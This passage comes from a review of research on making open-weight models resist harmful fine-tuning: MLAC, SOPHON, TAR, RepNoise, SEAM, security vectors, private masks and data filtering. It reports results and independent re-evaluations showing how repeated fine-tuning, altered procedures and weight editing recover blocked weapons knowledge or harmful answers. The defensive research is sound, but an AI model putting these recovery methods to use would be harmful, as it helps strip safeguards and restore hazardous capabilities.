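$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \Big( \ell^{d} - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell^{h}_{k} \Big)$$

where $\ell^{d}$ is the loss on professions, $\ell^{h}_{k}$ is the loss on gender after $k$ steps of the inner loop, and $\eta$ is the learning rate of the outer loop.

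A high loss can be misleading when a question has only two answers. A model that always guesses the wrong gender has a very high loss, but anyone can reverse its guesses and get the right answer every time. Henderson and colleagues therefore added a correction that rescaled the copy's outputs to make them as accurate as possible before measuring the loss. The outer loop could then succeed only by making the outputs uninformative. The correction modestly improved the block in their tests.

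To test the finished model, the researchers simulated an adversary with a limited number of labelled biographies and 50 fine-tuning trials with different settings. The adversary could use the full evaluation set to choose the best settings, which is more help than a real one would have. They repeated the search six times with different random seeds and biographies. With 16 steps in the inner loop, the blocked model identified gender about as well as a randomly initialised one, even though the adversary could fine-tune for up to 1,000 steps. This held for every amount of data they tried, so the block was close to perfect by their own data measure.

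Simulating the adversary's fine-tuning during training seems to have been essential. Henderson and colleagues also tried adversarial censoring, an older method that removes from a model's internal features whatever a classifier could use to guess gender. It amounts to MLAC with no inner steps and no correction, so it never simulates fine-tuning. It made no apparent difference once the adversary had fine-tuned the model.

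The experiment is a proof of concept with one very small model and one pair of tasks, and the adversary's biographies came from the same collection as the defender's. Henderson and colleagues left larger models, related datasets and other ways of fine-tuning to future work.

### Image models

SOPHON, a method developed by Deng and colleagues, alternates between two kinds of update. The first simulates 50 steps of fine-tuning on the blocked images, with varying learning rates and batch sizes, and changes the starting weights so that the fine-tuning works less well. The second trains the model on its original task as usual.

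Deng and colleagues found that maximising the usual loss made training unstable. If $\hat{y}$ is the probability that a classifier gives to the right answer, its cross-entropy loss is $-\log \hat{y}$. The gradient of this loss with respect to the classifier's raw score for the right answer has size $1 - \hat{y}$. As the defence pushes $\hat{y}$ down from 0.5 to 0.01, the gradient grows from 0.5 to 0.99, so the updates get bigger and training easily diverges. They replaced this loss with one based on $-\log(1 - \hat{y})$, whose gradient has size $\hat{y}$ and so shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01 over the same range.

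Another replacement loss pushes the classifier towards giving every answer the same probability. It requires no labels but is less precise. In an example from Deng and colleagues, the loss based on labels could stop a model from learning to classify photographs of faces by race while leaving it able to classify them in other ways. The loss without labels would block every kind of classification of those photographs.

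In the main test, they started with a classifier that recognised ten simple kinds of object and trained it to resist learning CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. After 20 passes through the CIFAR-10 training data, the ordinary pretrained classifier reached 84.8% accuracy, a network trained from scratch reached 62.7%, and the protected classifier reached 15.2% (guessing would score 10%). The protected classifier's accuracy on its original task fell from 99.6% to 96.2%. By Henderson and colleagues' data measure, pretraining raised the ordinary classifier's accuracy by 22.1 points and lowered the protected one's by 47.5 points, so anyone who wanted a CIFAR-10 classifier would have done better to start from random weights than from the protected classifier. The results were similar for four other sets of images and four other network designs.

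SOPHON also blocked a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, from learning to generate faces. After 20 passes through the training data, the protected model's error on faces was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch. The unprotected model reached 0.457 after one pass. The protected model's error on its original images rose slightly, from 0.478 to 0.500.

But the block on the classifier weakened with longer training. Deng and colleagues tried five optimizers. Accuracy was still rising after 20 passes with three of them, including Adam, the one SOPHON had simulated, so they continued those for another 30. Two of the three then averaged 75.6% and 78.8%, better than training from scratch but worse than fine-tuning an unprotected model. The third averaged 49.8%, with a standard deviation of 32 points across five runs, so some runs must have recovered most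 of the skill while others learned little. Deng and colleagues estimate that this gain over training from scratch took about ten times the effort, so the block's lasting effect was to make the skill harder to recover.

### Large language models

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model with 8 billion weights. They called their method TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) and made separate versions to block weapons-related knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

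TAR begins with an ordinary unlearning step. This trains the model so that text from the forget domain produces random internal activity, while a second loss preserves its predictions on other text. Fine-tuning easily reverses this step if nothing follows it. The biology version scored 27.3% on WMDP's biology questions after unlearning, but an average of 61.6% once the researchers had fine-tuned it in various ways. TAR then adds 750 rounds of meta-learning, each of which simulates fine-tuning runs of up to 64 steps. The objective is

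$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{TR} \, \mathbb{E}_{attack \sim \mathcal{A}_{train}} \big[ L_{TR}(attack(\theta); D_{TR}) \big] + \lambda_{retain} \, L_{retain}(\theta; D_{retain})$$

$\mathcal{A}_{train}$ is the collection of simulated fine-tuning runs, and $attack(\theta)$ denotes the weights that one run produces. $L_{TR}$, the tamper-resistance loss, is low when the fine-tuned model is still bad at predicting text from the forget domain, $D_{TR}$. $L_{retain}$ is low when the model predicts benign text well and its internal activity on that text has changed little. The two values of $\lambda$ set the balance between the terms.

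The choice of $L_{TR}$ turned out to matter a great deal. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its cross-entropy loss is high when it gives the right token a low probability. MLAC's approach would be to maximise this loss. Tamirisa and colleagues maximised entropy instead, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all possible tokens:

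$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. The two goals can favour quite different models. Suppose that only four tokens exist and the model gives 97% to a wrong one and 1% to each of the others. Its cross-entropy loss is high, at about 4.6, but its entropy is only about 0.17. If it gives all four tokens 25%, the loss falls to 1.39 and the entropy rises to 1.39, the highest possible value. Maximising cross-entropy therefore favours a model that is confidently wrong, while maximising entropy favours one that has no idea.

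Tamirisa and colleagues give two reasons why maximising cross-entropy worked badly. The first is that training can diverge, as Deng and colleagues also found. The second is that, even when they capped the loss to prevent this, the defence raised it sharply only for the first few steps of simulated fine-tuning. The loss was low again at later steps, so someone who kept training would soon have recovered the knowledge. When they maximised entropy instead, the loss eventually stayed high throughout the simulated run. A model that spreads its probability evenly cannot give the right token a high probability, so high entropy keeps the loss from falling. In one test of 1,000 fine-tuning steps on biology, the loss never fell below 7, equivalent to a probability of about one in 1,100 for the right token. An ordinary unlearning method failed in fewer than 20 steps of the same test.

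They then fine-tuned the biology version in 26 ways and the other two versions in 24 ways, usually for 500 steps, and repeated each test three times. The table gives scores in percent, and guessing would score 25%. RMU is the unlearning method Li and colleagues introduced alongside WMDP.

| Subject | WMDP, no defence | WMDP, TAR before fine-tuning | WMDP, TAR after fine-tuning (average) | WMDP, RMU after fine-tuning (average) | Other knowledge, no defence | Other knowledge, TAR |
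|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 64.9 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 46.0 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 42.2 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

On these averages, TAR kept scores near the level of guessing, while RMU lost most of its effect. Adapted versions of two earlier defences, SOPHON and MLAC, did much worse than TAR on the same model. SOPHON reduced general-knowledge scores to roughly the level of guessing, and MLAC left them between 36.0% and 49.1%. Tamirisa and colleagues had to alter both methods to fit language models, so the results reflect the difficulty of adapting them more than how well they work as designed.

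The method substantially reduced benign knowledge. Scores on the rest of MMLU fell by 12.6 points in the biology version and by 10.6 points on average. The biology version lost about 30% of its advantage over guessing, and about 60% of its drop came from the initial unlearning step. These scores exclude the MMLU subjects related to the blocked one, so they don't measure damage to the adjacent domain. A developer can preserve more benign knowledge by giving the tamper-resistance loss less weight. With a quarter of the weight, the biology version scored 62.5% on other knowledge instead of 54.7%, but its average WMDP score after fine-tuning rose from 35.2% to 39.9%.

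TAR was much less successful at protecting a tendency. In a separate experiment, Tamirisa and colleagues used it to make the model's refusal of harmful requests harder to remove. After fine-tuning, attempts to get a harmful answer from the protected model succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chat model. The protected model also scored lower on conversation quality, at 6.3 out of 10 compared with 8.1.

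### Whether the protected models could learn anything else

The second term in each of these objectives preserves the model's current performance on benign tasks. The objectives don't reward the model for remaining easy to teach, so only a separate test can show whether it can still learn other skills.

Henderson and colleagues fine-tuned their blocked model on professions, the task they wanted to keep, and it learned from few examples better than the ordinary BERT-tiny. They note that the comparison favours MLAC, because its training had already included that task. They did not test benign tasks that the model had not seen. Neither did Deng and colleagues in their main experiments, which checked only that SOPHON's models could still do their original tasks. Those experiments would not show whether a classifier that cannot learn CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles is also unable to learn to tell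 flowers apart.

Tamirisa and colleagues did run such a test, fine-tuning the biology version on economics texts. Its score on two economics subjects in MMLU rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP biology score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The chemistry version gained 4.2 points in economics, and its WMDP chemistry score fell slightly. This is evidence that a protected model can be taught something benign without losing its protection.

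It is also weak evidence that the model can still learn other skills. Tamirisa and colleagues did not report how much an unprotected model would gain from the same texts, so nobody can tell whether TAR slowed learning. TAR had lowered general knowledge by more than ten points in both versions, so some of the gain may have been the model recovering economics it knew before the defence. Economics is also far from biology and chemistry, so it doesn't test the harder question of whether a protected model can learn harmless subjects closely related to the blocked one.

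There are reasons to doubt that a model trained with TAR can still learn other skills. For the forget domain in biology, Tamirisa and colleagues used texts that another language model had labelled as cell biology, plus a general biology dataset. Most of these texts were not about weapons, so TAR trained the model to resist learning a good deal of ordinary biology. The researchers also warn that people who fine-tune a protected model for benign purposes must keep material from the forget domain out of their data, or the model may perform poorly. A biologist who wanted to teach the model about cells could hardly leave that material out.

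The warning reflects what happened in tests where TAR succeeded. When the WMDP score stayed low after fine-tuning, the model's general knowledge was low too. The block seems to have come partly from damage to the whole model, which some other defences aim to cause. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because preserving general knowledge is then the attacker's problem. But it is a serious drawback for someone with a benign purpose whose data overlaps with the forget domain.

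### Resistance to fine-tuning that nobody rehearsed

All three methods depend on the simulated fine-tuning resembling whatever people try later. The protection generalises fairly well to longer training. MLAC simulated 16 steps and resisted up to 1,000, while TAR simulated 64 and mostly resisted 500. Tamirisa and colleagues found that longer simulations gave more protection. As they raised the length from 8 to 64 steps, the loss in a later test stayed high for longer with each increase. Longer simulations also need more computation, which they expect to be an obstacle for larger models.

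TAR generalised less well to different kinds of fine-tuning. One kind had defeated early versions of the method, so Tamirisa and colleagues added it to the rehearsals. To see what difference this made, they also trained a version without it:

| WMDP biology score after fine-tuning (%) | Without this kind in rehearsals | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all 26 tests | 44.9 | 35.2 |
| Average over tests of this kind | 58.7 | 29.7 |

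They present this as evidence that a developer can patch weaknesses one at a time. It also shows that a kind of fine-tuning missing from the rehearsals could restore much of the blocked knowledge. A developer cannot patch copies that have already been released, so the rehearsals have to include every important kind of fine-tuning before release. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR's resistance varied for some kinds of fine-tuning that were not in its rehearsals.

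### An independent re-evaluation

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested TAR again, along with RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's internal activity on harmful text towards random noise. They were not hostile to the general idea, since one of them, Peter Henderson, had been a lead author of the work on MLAC. The first version of the TAR paper had claimed, based on 28 tests, that TAR could resist up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

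Qi and colleagues repeated three of TAR's original tests five times each, using the original researchers' code and released biology model. Their results covered a range that included the published scores but extended much higher. In each test, the highest-scoring run got above 60% on WMDP's biology questions, close to the unprotected model's score, even though two of the tests had originally appeared to recover nothing. Some repeats of RepNoise's tests also made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one. Small changes to the fine-tuning procedure also led to consistent recovery.

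Repeated runs matter because a person who wants the blocked skill needs only one success. For the same reason, Qi and colleagues object to reporting an average over many tests. Of the 28 original tests on biology, 20 were variations of the same fine-tuning method on the same data, while only two used the most damaging method. If 26 tests left a model at 30% and two brought it back to 70%, for example, the average would be 32.9%, which would make the defence look successful. They ask researchers to state the limits of a defence the way safe ratings do. One common rating means only that an expert with a limited set of tools could not open the safe in 15 minutes.

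Qi and colleagues also question whether TAR removed the knowledge at all. Without any fine-tuning, the first released model scored close to chance on WMDP's biology questions in their standard format but above 45% when they presented the same questions differently. In other tests, fine-tuning on data that did not contain the missing knowledge largely restored the scores. The knowledge must therefore still have been in the weights. They suspect that TAR works mainly by making fine-tuning unstable.

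Tamirisa and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper. They blamed the weakness to differently presented questions on the benign training data, which they found contained a lot of material from the forget domain. They cleaned the data and trained new models. They also found a software fault that had made their original tests less random than intended by reusing data orderings from the rehearsals. After fixing it, they confirmed that results varied between repeats at 1,000 steps, but found consistent resistance at 500 steps in nearly all of their tests. The revised paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

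Qi and colleagues had already tested the retrained biology model, and most of their results come from it, including the repeated runs. They agree that changing the format of the questions no longer improved its performance. However, it had become overly sensitive to benign questions about biology, apparently as a result of the fix. They also tested it on a wider range of tasks than Tamirisa and colleagues had used, and it did notably worse than the original model. It also answered some harmful questions that the original model would have refused.

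The two groups now disagree less than their headline claims suggest. Qi and colleagues' repeated runs lasted 1,000 steps, so the results do not directly contradict the revised claim about 500 steps. Qi and colleagues also accept that TAR makes some kinds of fine-tuning less effective. But the difference between 500 and 1,000 steps is small in practice, because even thousands of steps can be quick and cheap. On this evidence, TAR delays people who use the kinds of fine-tuning it simulates during training, but it is not a reliable barrier to someone prepared to try several times.

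### Where these defences stand

Casper and colleagues reach a similar view of the whole field in their 2026 review, whose co-authors include Henderson and Dan Hendrycks, one of the senior researchers behind TAR. Developers of new defences often report that a model withstood fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. In other researchers' tests, the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps. Defences that survive repeated rounds of fine-tuning tend to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency. Researchers have mostly tested these defences against fine-tuning, and not yet thoroughly against other ways of changing a model's weights.

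In their review, Casper and colleagues suggest that defences might generalise better if developers trained models against a more varied set of changes to the weights, since each existing method covers only a narrow range. Developers could also run the defence for much longer, or during pretraining. Casper and colleagues do not know whether any of this will be enough. They say that methods applied after pretraining may have fundamental limits, and that it may be impossible to make some knowledge very hard to recover once a model has learned it.

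## Making harmful training slow or self-defeating

Other researchers have looked for ways to interfere with training without simulating whole fine-tuning runs, as MLAC and TAR require. A model learns a behaviour from examples only if it makes errors on them, has internal features to build on, and can correct the errors without ruining its other abilities. A defender can try to prevent any of these conditions from being met.

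### Who runs the fine-tuning

In provider-run fine-tuning, customers upload their examples and the company that owns the model trains it on its own servers. The customers never receive the weights, so the company can inspect the examples or change how the training works. In outsider-run fine-tuning, someone has a copy of the weights because the developer published them or somebody stole them. That person chooses the data, the loss and the length of training.

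*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* covers both settings and gives four conditions for a successful defence:

- Resistance: harmful training fails, or takes more steps than the person can afford.
- Stability: before any further training, the model does harmless tasks about as well as it did without the defence.
- Generalization: the defence also works against harmful examples that the developer did not use to build it. These may be new examples of the same kind of harm or, as a harder test, examples of a different kind.
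- Trainability: the model can still learn harmless tasks, to about the same level and in about the same number of steps as an undefended model.

A selective block has to prevent the model from learning one skill while preserving its trainability, meaning its ability to learn others. The paper recommends testing trainability on tasks the model does badly at first, since a model that already does a task well can score highly without learning anything.

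### Removing the features that training would build on

The same group then designed a defence and tested it against all four conditions. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) starts from evidence that safety training changes a model's behaviour but leaves its harmful abilities largely intact. A language model processes text through a series of layers. Each layer turns the previous layer's output into a new pattern of activity, called a representation, and the last layers turn this into a prediction. Training a model to do badly on harmful text mainly changes the last layers. The earlier layers still represent the text in an organised way, so a little fine-tuning can get the model to use those representations again.

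Their method, RepNoise, therefore changes the representations too. In simplified notation, its loss is

$$L = L_{harmless} - \beta \, L_{harmful} + \alpha \, L_{noise}$$

The first term keeps the model good at predicting harmless text, and the second makes it worse at predicting harmful answers. The third measures how much the model's internal activity on harmful text differs from random noise, and training reduces this difference at every layer. The third term is based on information theory. A later layer cannot recover information that an earlier one has lost, so if the activity were pure noise whatever the harmful text said, no later layer could use it to predict the next word.

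Rosati and colleagues applied RepNoise to the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model, using harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset that covers 14 categories of harm. They then fine-tuned both this model and an undefended one on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three strengths, and a classifier rated the harmfulness of the models' answers from 0 to 1. The undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, while the RepNoise model's stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. A version of RepNoise without the noise term reached 0.77. The defence gave no protection when the researchers kept the earliest layers fixed while building it, but fixing a dozen of the later layers made almost no difference.

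RepNoise also did well on stability and trainability. MMLU accuracy fell only from 46% to 45%. After training on five tasks that involve turning text into structured data, the RepNoise model performed at least as well as the undefended one, including on the video-game task that the group's earlier immunized model had failed to learn. These tasks have little in common with answering harmful questions, so the results provide little evidence about whether the model can still learn benign skills close to the blocked behaviour.

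The defence generalized unevenly. It still worked when the researchers left five categories of harm out of the defence data and then trained the model on them. It failed against harmful questions from another dataset, and a defence built on harmful questions did not stop the model from learning to write toxic text. Harmless training could also weaken the defence. After the model had learned one of the five benign tasks, a round of harmful training raised its score to 0.27, whereas the same training had previously raised it only to 0.08. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that stronger training with a thorough search of settings can defeat RepNoise, and Qi and colleagues' repeated tests confirmed that it is fragile.

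RepNoise may also have had little skill to block. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless text using only the model's internal activity. It was no more accurate on the undefended model after harmful fine-tuning than before, which suggests that the fine-tuning drew on information the model already had. A network with random weights scored between 0.82 and 0.86 after training on 10,000 harmful examples, because it learned to imitate their wording. A high score on this scale therefore doesn't mean that a model could help anyone do harm.

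### Making harmful training damage the model

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes a method, SEAM, that lets harmful training go ahead but tries to make it ruin the model. SEAM uses the first-order formula for transfer, in which a training step on one task harms another if the inner product of their gradients is negative. In the earlier example with two weights and a learning rate of 0.01, the blocked skill had the gradient (2, 2). If ordinary benign data had the gradient (−2.2, −1.8), the inner product would be −8. A step that lowered the loss on the blocked skill by about 0.08 would then raise the loss on benign data by about the same amount.

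SEAM's loss has three parts. The first is the cosine between the gradient from harmful examples and the gradient from benign ones, which training pushes towards −1, where the two point in exactly opposite directions. The second raises the loss on harmful answers, so an attacker needs more training steps to lower it again and damages the model more in the process. The third trains the model to refuse the same harmful questions. Without this third part, the model's general performance fell almost to the level of guessing before any attack.

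Working out how to turn two gradients away from each other requires second derivatives, which are impractical to compute for billions of weights. Wang, Zhu and Wang approximate them by shifting the weights slightly and measuring how the gradients change. This roughly triples the training time but avoids simulating a whole fine-tuning run.

They built the defence from 4,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails, refusals to the same questions, and 4,000 ordinary instructions with answers. It lowered Llama 2's average score on four general benchmarks only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 other harmful examples at five strengths, repeating each test 20 times. The table gives average scores in percent. Guessing would score roughly 25% on the benchmarks.

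| Strength of harmful training | Harmfulness, undefended | Benchmarks, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | Benchmarks, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 2 | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 3 | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 4 | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 5 (strongest) | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

Weak training left the SEAM model usable but still harmless, while strong training made it collapse. The paper's examples of output after collapse are strings of disconnected words such as "the" and "to". The collapse disappeared when the researchers removed the gradient term from the loss. Gentle training for up to 50,000 steps also failed to get around the defence. Harmfulness stayed below 10%, and the longest runs ended in collapse.

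The evidence that the SEAM model can still learn other skills is better than for most defences. After fine-tuning on benign tasks, it scored 94.4% on judging the sentiment of sentences and 17.3% on mathematical word problems, compared with 94.0% and 18.8% for the undefended model. After training on mathematics, medicine or law and politics, it was within 1.5 points of the undefended model each time. Wang, Zhu and Wang also fine-tuned it on 2,000 harmless questions that sound dangerous, their closest test to an adjacent domain. Its benchmark average rose slightly, and it still refused 98% of unsafe questions. Some harmful examples in a customer's data set did not make the model collapse either. When a fifth of the training examples were harmful, its benchmark average stayed at 50.8% and harmfulness reached only 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model.

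The defence did less well on other models. Applying it alone lowered the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1's benchmark performance by more than six points. Wang, Zhu and Wang count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its benchmark average stays above 30%. None of the attacks in their main tests on Llama 2 achieved this, but some of their other results meet both conditions. For example, a smaller Llama 3 model reached 17.5% harmfulness with a benchmark average of 40.4%, though the undefended version reached 77.4% harmfulness.

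### What a broken model shows

A model that can only produce strings of "the" and "to" has not learned the harmful task, but it has also lost every other skill. If SEAM is selective, the selective model is the published one, which learns from benign training and breaks down under harmful training. That model is unable to learn the blocked skill only if every way of teaching that skill leads to a collapse, including ways nobody has tried.

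Wang, Zhu and Wang tried to repair a collapsed model with 10,000 new examples, using 50 times as much computation as the attack. The model's benchmark average never rose above 25.8%, and they suggest that a full repair might take as much computation as training from scratch. The difficulty of repair matters less for an open-weight model, because anyone who breaks one copy can go back to the original file and try again. The work of recovering then depends on how many attempts they need to find a way of training that avoids the collapse.

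The blocked ability also remains in the weights. Editing the weights directly to stop the model from refusing, instead of training it on harmful examples, produced harmful answers from the SEAM model 98% of the time, compared with 99% for the ordinary model. SEAM's trap depends on someone following the harmful gradient, which this kind of editing doesn't do. Adding more varied refusals to the defence cut the rate of harmful answers to 36%.

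Using SEAM to block a real skill could also make similar benign skills harmful to teach. A benign skill may have almost the same gradient as the blocked one, as the close skill did in the two-weight example. If SEAM turns the blocked skill's gradient against benign data in general, it may do the same to the similar skill's gradient, and teaching that skill would then also damage the model. The test on harmless questions that sound dangerous is reassuring, but it measures the model's willingness to answer. Nobody has shown that SEAM could, for example, block one branch of biology and leave the model able to learn a closely related one.

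Independent tests of similar defences give some reason for caution. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) divide fifteen defences into "anchoring" methods such as RepNoise and TAR, which try to keep a model from learning harmful behaviour, and "self-destruction" methods such as SEAM. They tested six other defences on four models by fine-tuning for 3,375 steps and measuring the results along the way. By the end, harmfulness had risen in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the six, CTRAP, trains a model to collapse after a single simulated step of harmful training. In one CTRAP run, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while general capability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501.

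Zloczower and colleagues ran each test once, with a single harmful dataset, and did not include SEAM or RepNoise. One defence, VAA, kept one model's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, but that model was much less capable than the undefended version from the start. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) also suggests that defences built in before release may share limits against attackers who adapt their methods. The SEAM paper's tests of long training are encouraging, but other researchers would need to repeat them.

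### Leaving the model nothing to learn

*Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proposes security vectors, which are for companies that run the fine-tuning themselves. A model learns from its errors, so if it already gives the answer in a training example a high probability, the gradient is small and the weights hardly change. The company can therefore stop a model from learning harmful behaviour by making the model act during training as if it had already learned that behaviour.

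The provider first adds a small set of extra parameters, called security vectors, and trains only these on harmful examples until the model answers harmful questions. It then fine-tunes the original weights on the customer's data with the vectors switched on but held fixed. Suppose a word in a harmful answer has a probability of 0.05 without the vectors and 0.98 with them (invented figures). The gradient with respect to the word's raw score, which is one minus the probability, then falls from 0.95 to 0.02, so the example barely changes the weights. Benign examples still produce errors and change the weights as usual. After training, the provider removes the vectors, and the model refuses harmful questions again.

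Zhou and colleagues improve this method in two ways. While training the vectors, they adjust the model's weights to imitate the changes fine-tuning will cause, so that the vectors keep working during fine-tuning. They also add a penalty for any changes the vectors cause in the model's predictions on unrelated text. Without this penalty, the vectors blocked harmful behaviour even more completely, but the model learned its benign task less well.

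Zhou and colleagues made the vectors from only 100 harmful examples and tested them on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model. A GPT model rated the chat model's answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. The original model averaged 1.02. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the average to 3.73, and 1,000 examples raised it to 4.09. With security vectors, the same fine-tuning produced averages of 1.08 and 1.06, and no answer scored 5.

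They also mixed the 1,000 harmful examples with 100 questions and answers about invented people. With the vectors on, the model learned the new facts perfectly, while its harmfulness rose only to 1.12. This tests selective learning directly, because both kinds of material were in the same training run. However, the new facts were easy to memorise and unrelated to the harmful material.

The vectors worked less well on a version of Llama 2 that had received little safety training. When the researchers trained it on general instructions and 1,000 harmful examples together, the vectors reduced its harmfulness from 4.00 to 2.36. The vectors cannot remove harmful behaviour that a model already has. They are also specific to their target, since vectors made from harmful answers did little to stop a model from learning to give false ones. When Rosati and colleagues ran a heavier test with their own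 version of the method, harmfulness still reached 0.66 on their scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.73 for the undefended model.

### Choosing who can teach the model

A fourth method tries to make a model resist being taught anything, except by people who have a secret list of some of its weights. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, call it private mask pre-training. After a short warm-up, the developer selects the 70% of weights with the largest gradients, and the list of these weights is the mask. Pretraining then changes only those weights and leaves the other 30% at their random starting values, although the network still uses all the weights to make predictions. The developer publishes every weight but keeps the mask secret.

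Someone with the mask can fine-tune only the weights that pretraining changed, but anyone else will normally change all the weights. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that this disrupts the model, because the trained weights have adapted to the values of the weights that pretraining left fixed. With this method, the developer does not need to know in advance what people will try to teach the model, whereas RepNoise, SEAM and security vectors all need examples of the behaviour to block.

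They trained small models from scratch and fine-tuned them on standard tests of language understanding. The table gives the percent accuracy of their version of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, when someone fine-tunes it without the mask.

| Task | Ordinary model, before | Ordinary model, after | Masked model, before | Masked model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the sentiment of a sentence | 50.7 | 83.1 | 50.8 | 76.0 |
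| Judging whether a passage answers a question | 50.6 | 79.4 | 50.7 | 63.8 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 52.7 | 54.2 | 53.8 | 46.6 |

"Non-fine-tunable" overstates these results. On sentiment, the masked model still gained 25 points, more than three-quarters of the ordinary model's gain. The evidence that masking preserves the model's original ability is also weak, because both models scored close to chance on many of the tests before fine-tuning. People with the mask got better results than people without it, but the paper says this makes up for only part of the loss.

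More fundamentally, the mask restricts who can teach the model, not which skills they can teach it. A biologist with a harmless purpose and someone who wants to build a weapon face the same obstacle without the mask, and either could teach the model anything if they had it. The mask is also a secret that anyone who has it can pass on. Wang, Li and colleagues did not test the method on a harmful skill.

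### Selectivity and control

| Method | Who runs the fine-tuning | What the method makes hard to learn | Benign tasks that the model could still learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | Outsiders | Harmful answers similar to the defence data | Turning text into structured data |
| SEAM | Outsiders | Harmful answers, with a collapse under strong training | Several, including questions that only sound dangerous |
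| Security vectors | The provider | The behaviour used to make the vectors | Facts about invented people |
| Private mask | Outsiders | Every task, to varying degrees | All tasks less well without the mask |

Security vectors offer the clearest separation between what a model learns and what it does not, but they work only while the provider controls the training. Someone who has downloaded the weights would leave the vectors out. A provider can also screen the examples a customer uploads and test the finished model before making it available, so it can tolerate a defence that sometimes fails.

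RepNoise and SEAM work without any of this support, and both start with a chat model that can already produce harmful answers once it stops refusing. Their results are therefore about blocking access to an ability the model already has. An outsider would have much less to recover from a model that had never learned it.

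## Leaving the skill out of the training data

Filtering the training data gives a model little chance to learn a subject. Some companies already do this. OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss describes filtering the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers had mentioned filtering, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result.

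To measure a filter's effect, researchers must train at least two models from scratch, one on all the data and one on the filtered data. Few groups outside the large companies can afford this. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained the models for *Deep Ignorance*, their public test of filtering, under a computing contract worth $476,000.

### How the filter works

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove dual-use biology, as represented by the WMDP benchmark. Their filter has two stages:

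1. A keyword list. A Llama model read about 15,000 of the scientific papers that Li and colleagues had collected as material for models to forget, and picked out technical terms that seldom appear in general text. The researchers dropped terms that were too common in other biology papers, which left 6,178. A program then searches every training document and flags any that contains at least two of the terms.
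2. A classifier. A small language model, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, reads each flagged document and estimates the probability that it contains the unwanted knowledge. The filter removes the document if the estimate is above a threshold and keeps it otherwise.

An essay on Albert Camus would pass the first stage, the keyword search. A public health leaflet that happened to use two of the keywords would go to the classifier, which should let it through. The keyword search takes little enough computation to run on more than 400 million documents, and it leaves fewer than one in ten for the classifier to check. Building the two-stage filter and applying it to all the data took 0.83% as much computation as training one model.

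The researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little. In two tests, the keyword list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but between 42% and 56% of the documents it flagged were not relevant. A random sample of the terms includes "bioinformatics", "memory b cells" and "inactivated vaccines", so the list also catches a lot of ordinary medicine and immunology. The classifier was also strict, with a probability threshold of only about 1%.

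They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion came from general web text, and the last 50 billion included more science and more examples of questions and instructions. The "strong filter" used only the keyword list throughout and removed 8.42% of the documents from the first part and 9.36% from the second. The "weak filter" treated the first part the same way but added the classifier for the second, where it removed only 4.96%. To keep the amount of science about the same, they replaced the removed documents with others that the keyword list had flagged and the classifier had cleared.

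### What the filtered models knew

The table gives scores in percent. Guessing would score about 25% on the first four tests.

| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8 | 41.2 | 39.9 |
| WMDP biology, without questions that models can answer from the options alone | 43.0 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| WMDP biology, no options shown | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
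| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
| Average of MMLU and three tests of language and common sense | 56.0 | 57.9 | 55.5 |

The filters' measured effect depended on the form of the test. When the test showed no answer options, the weak filter cut the model's advantage over guessing from 11.3 points to 1.8, and the strong filter eliminated it. On the multiple-choice questions in the second row, the weak filter only halved the advantage, from 18 points to 9. The filtered models may have kept some relevant knowledge or used general knowledge of biology to rule out wrong options.

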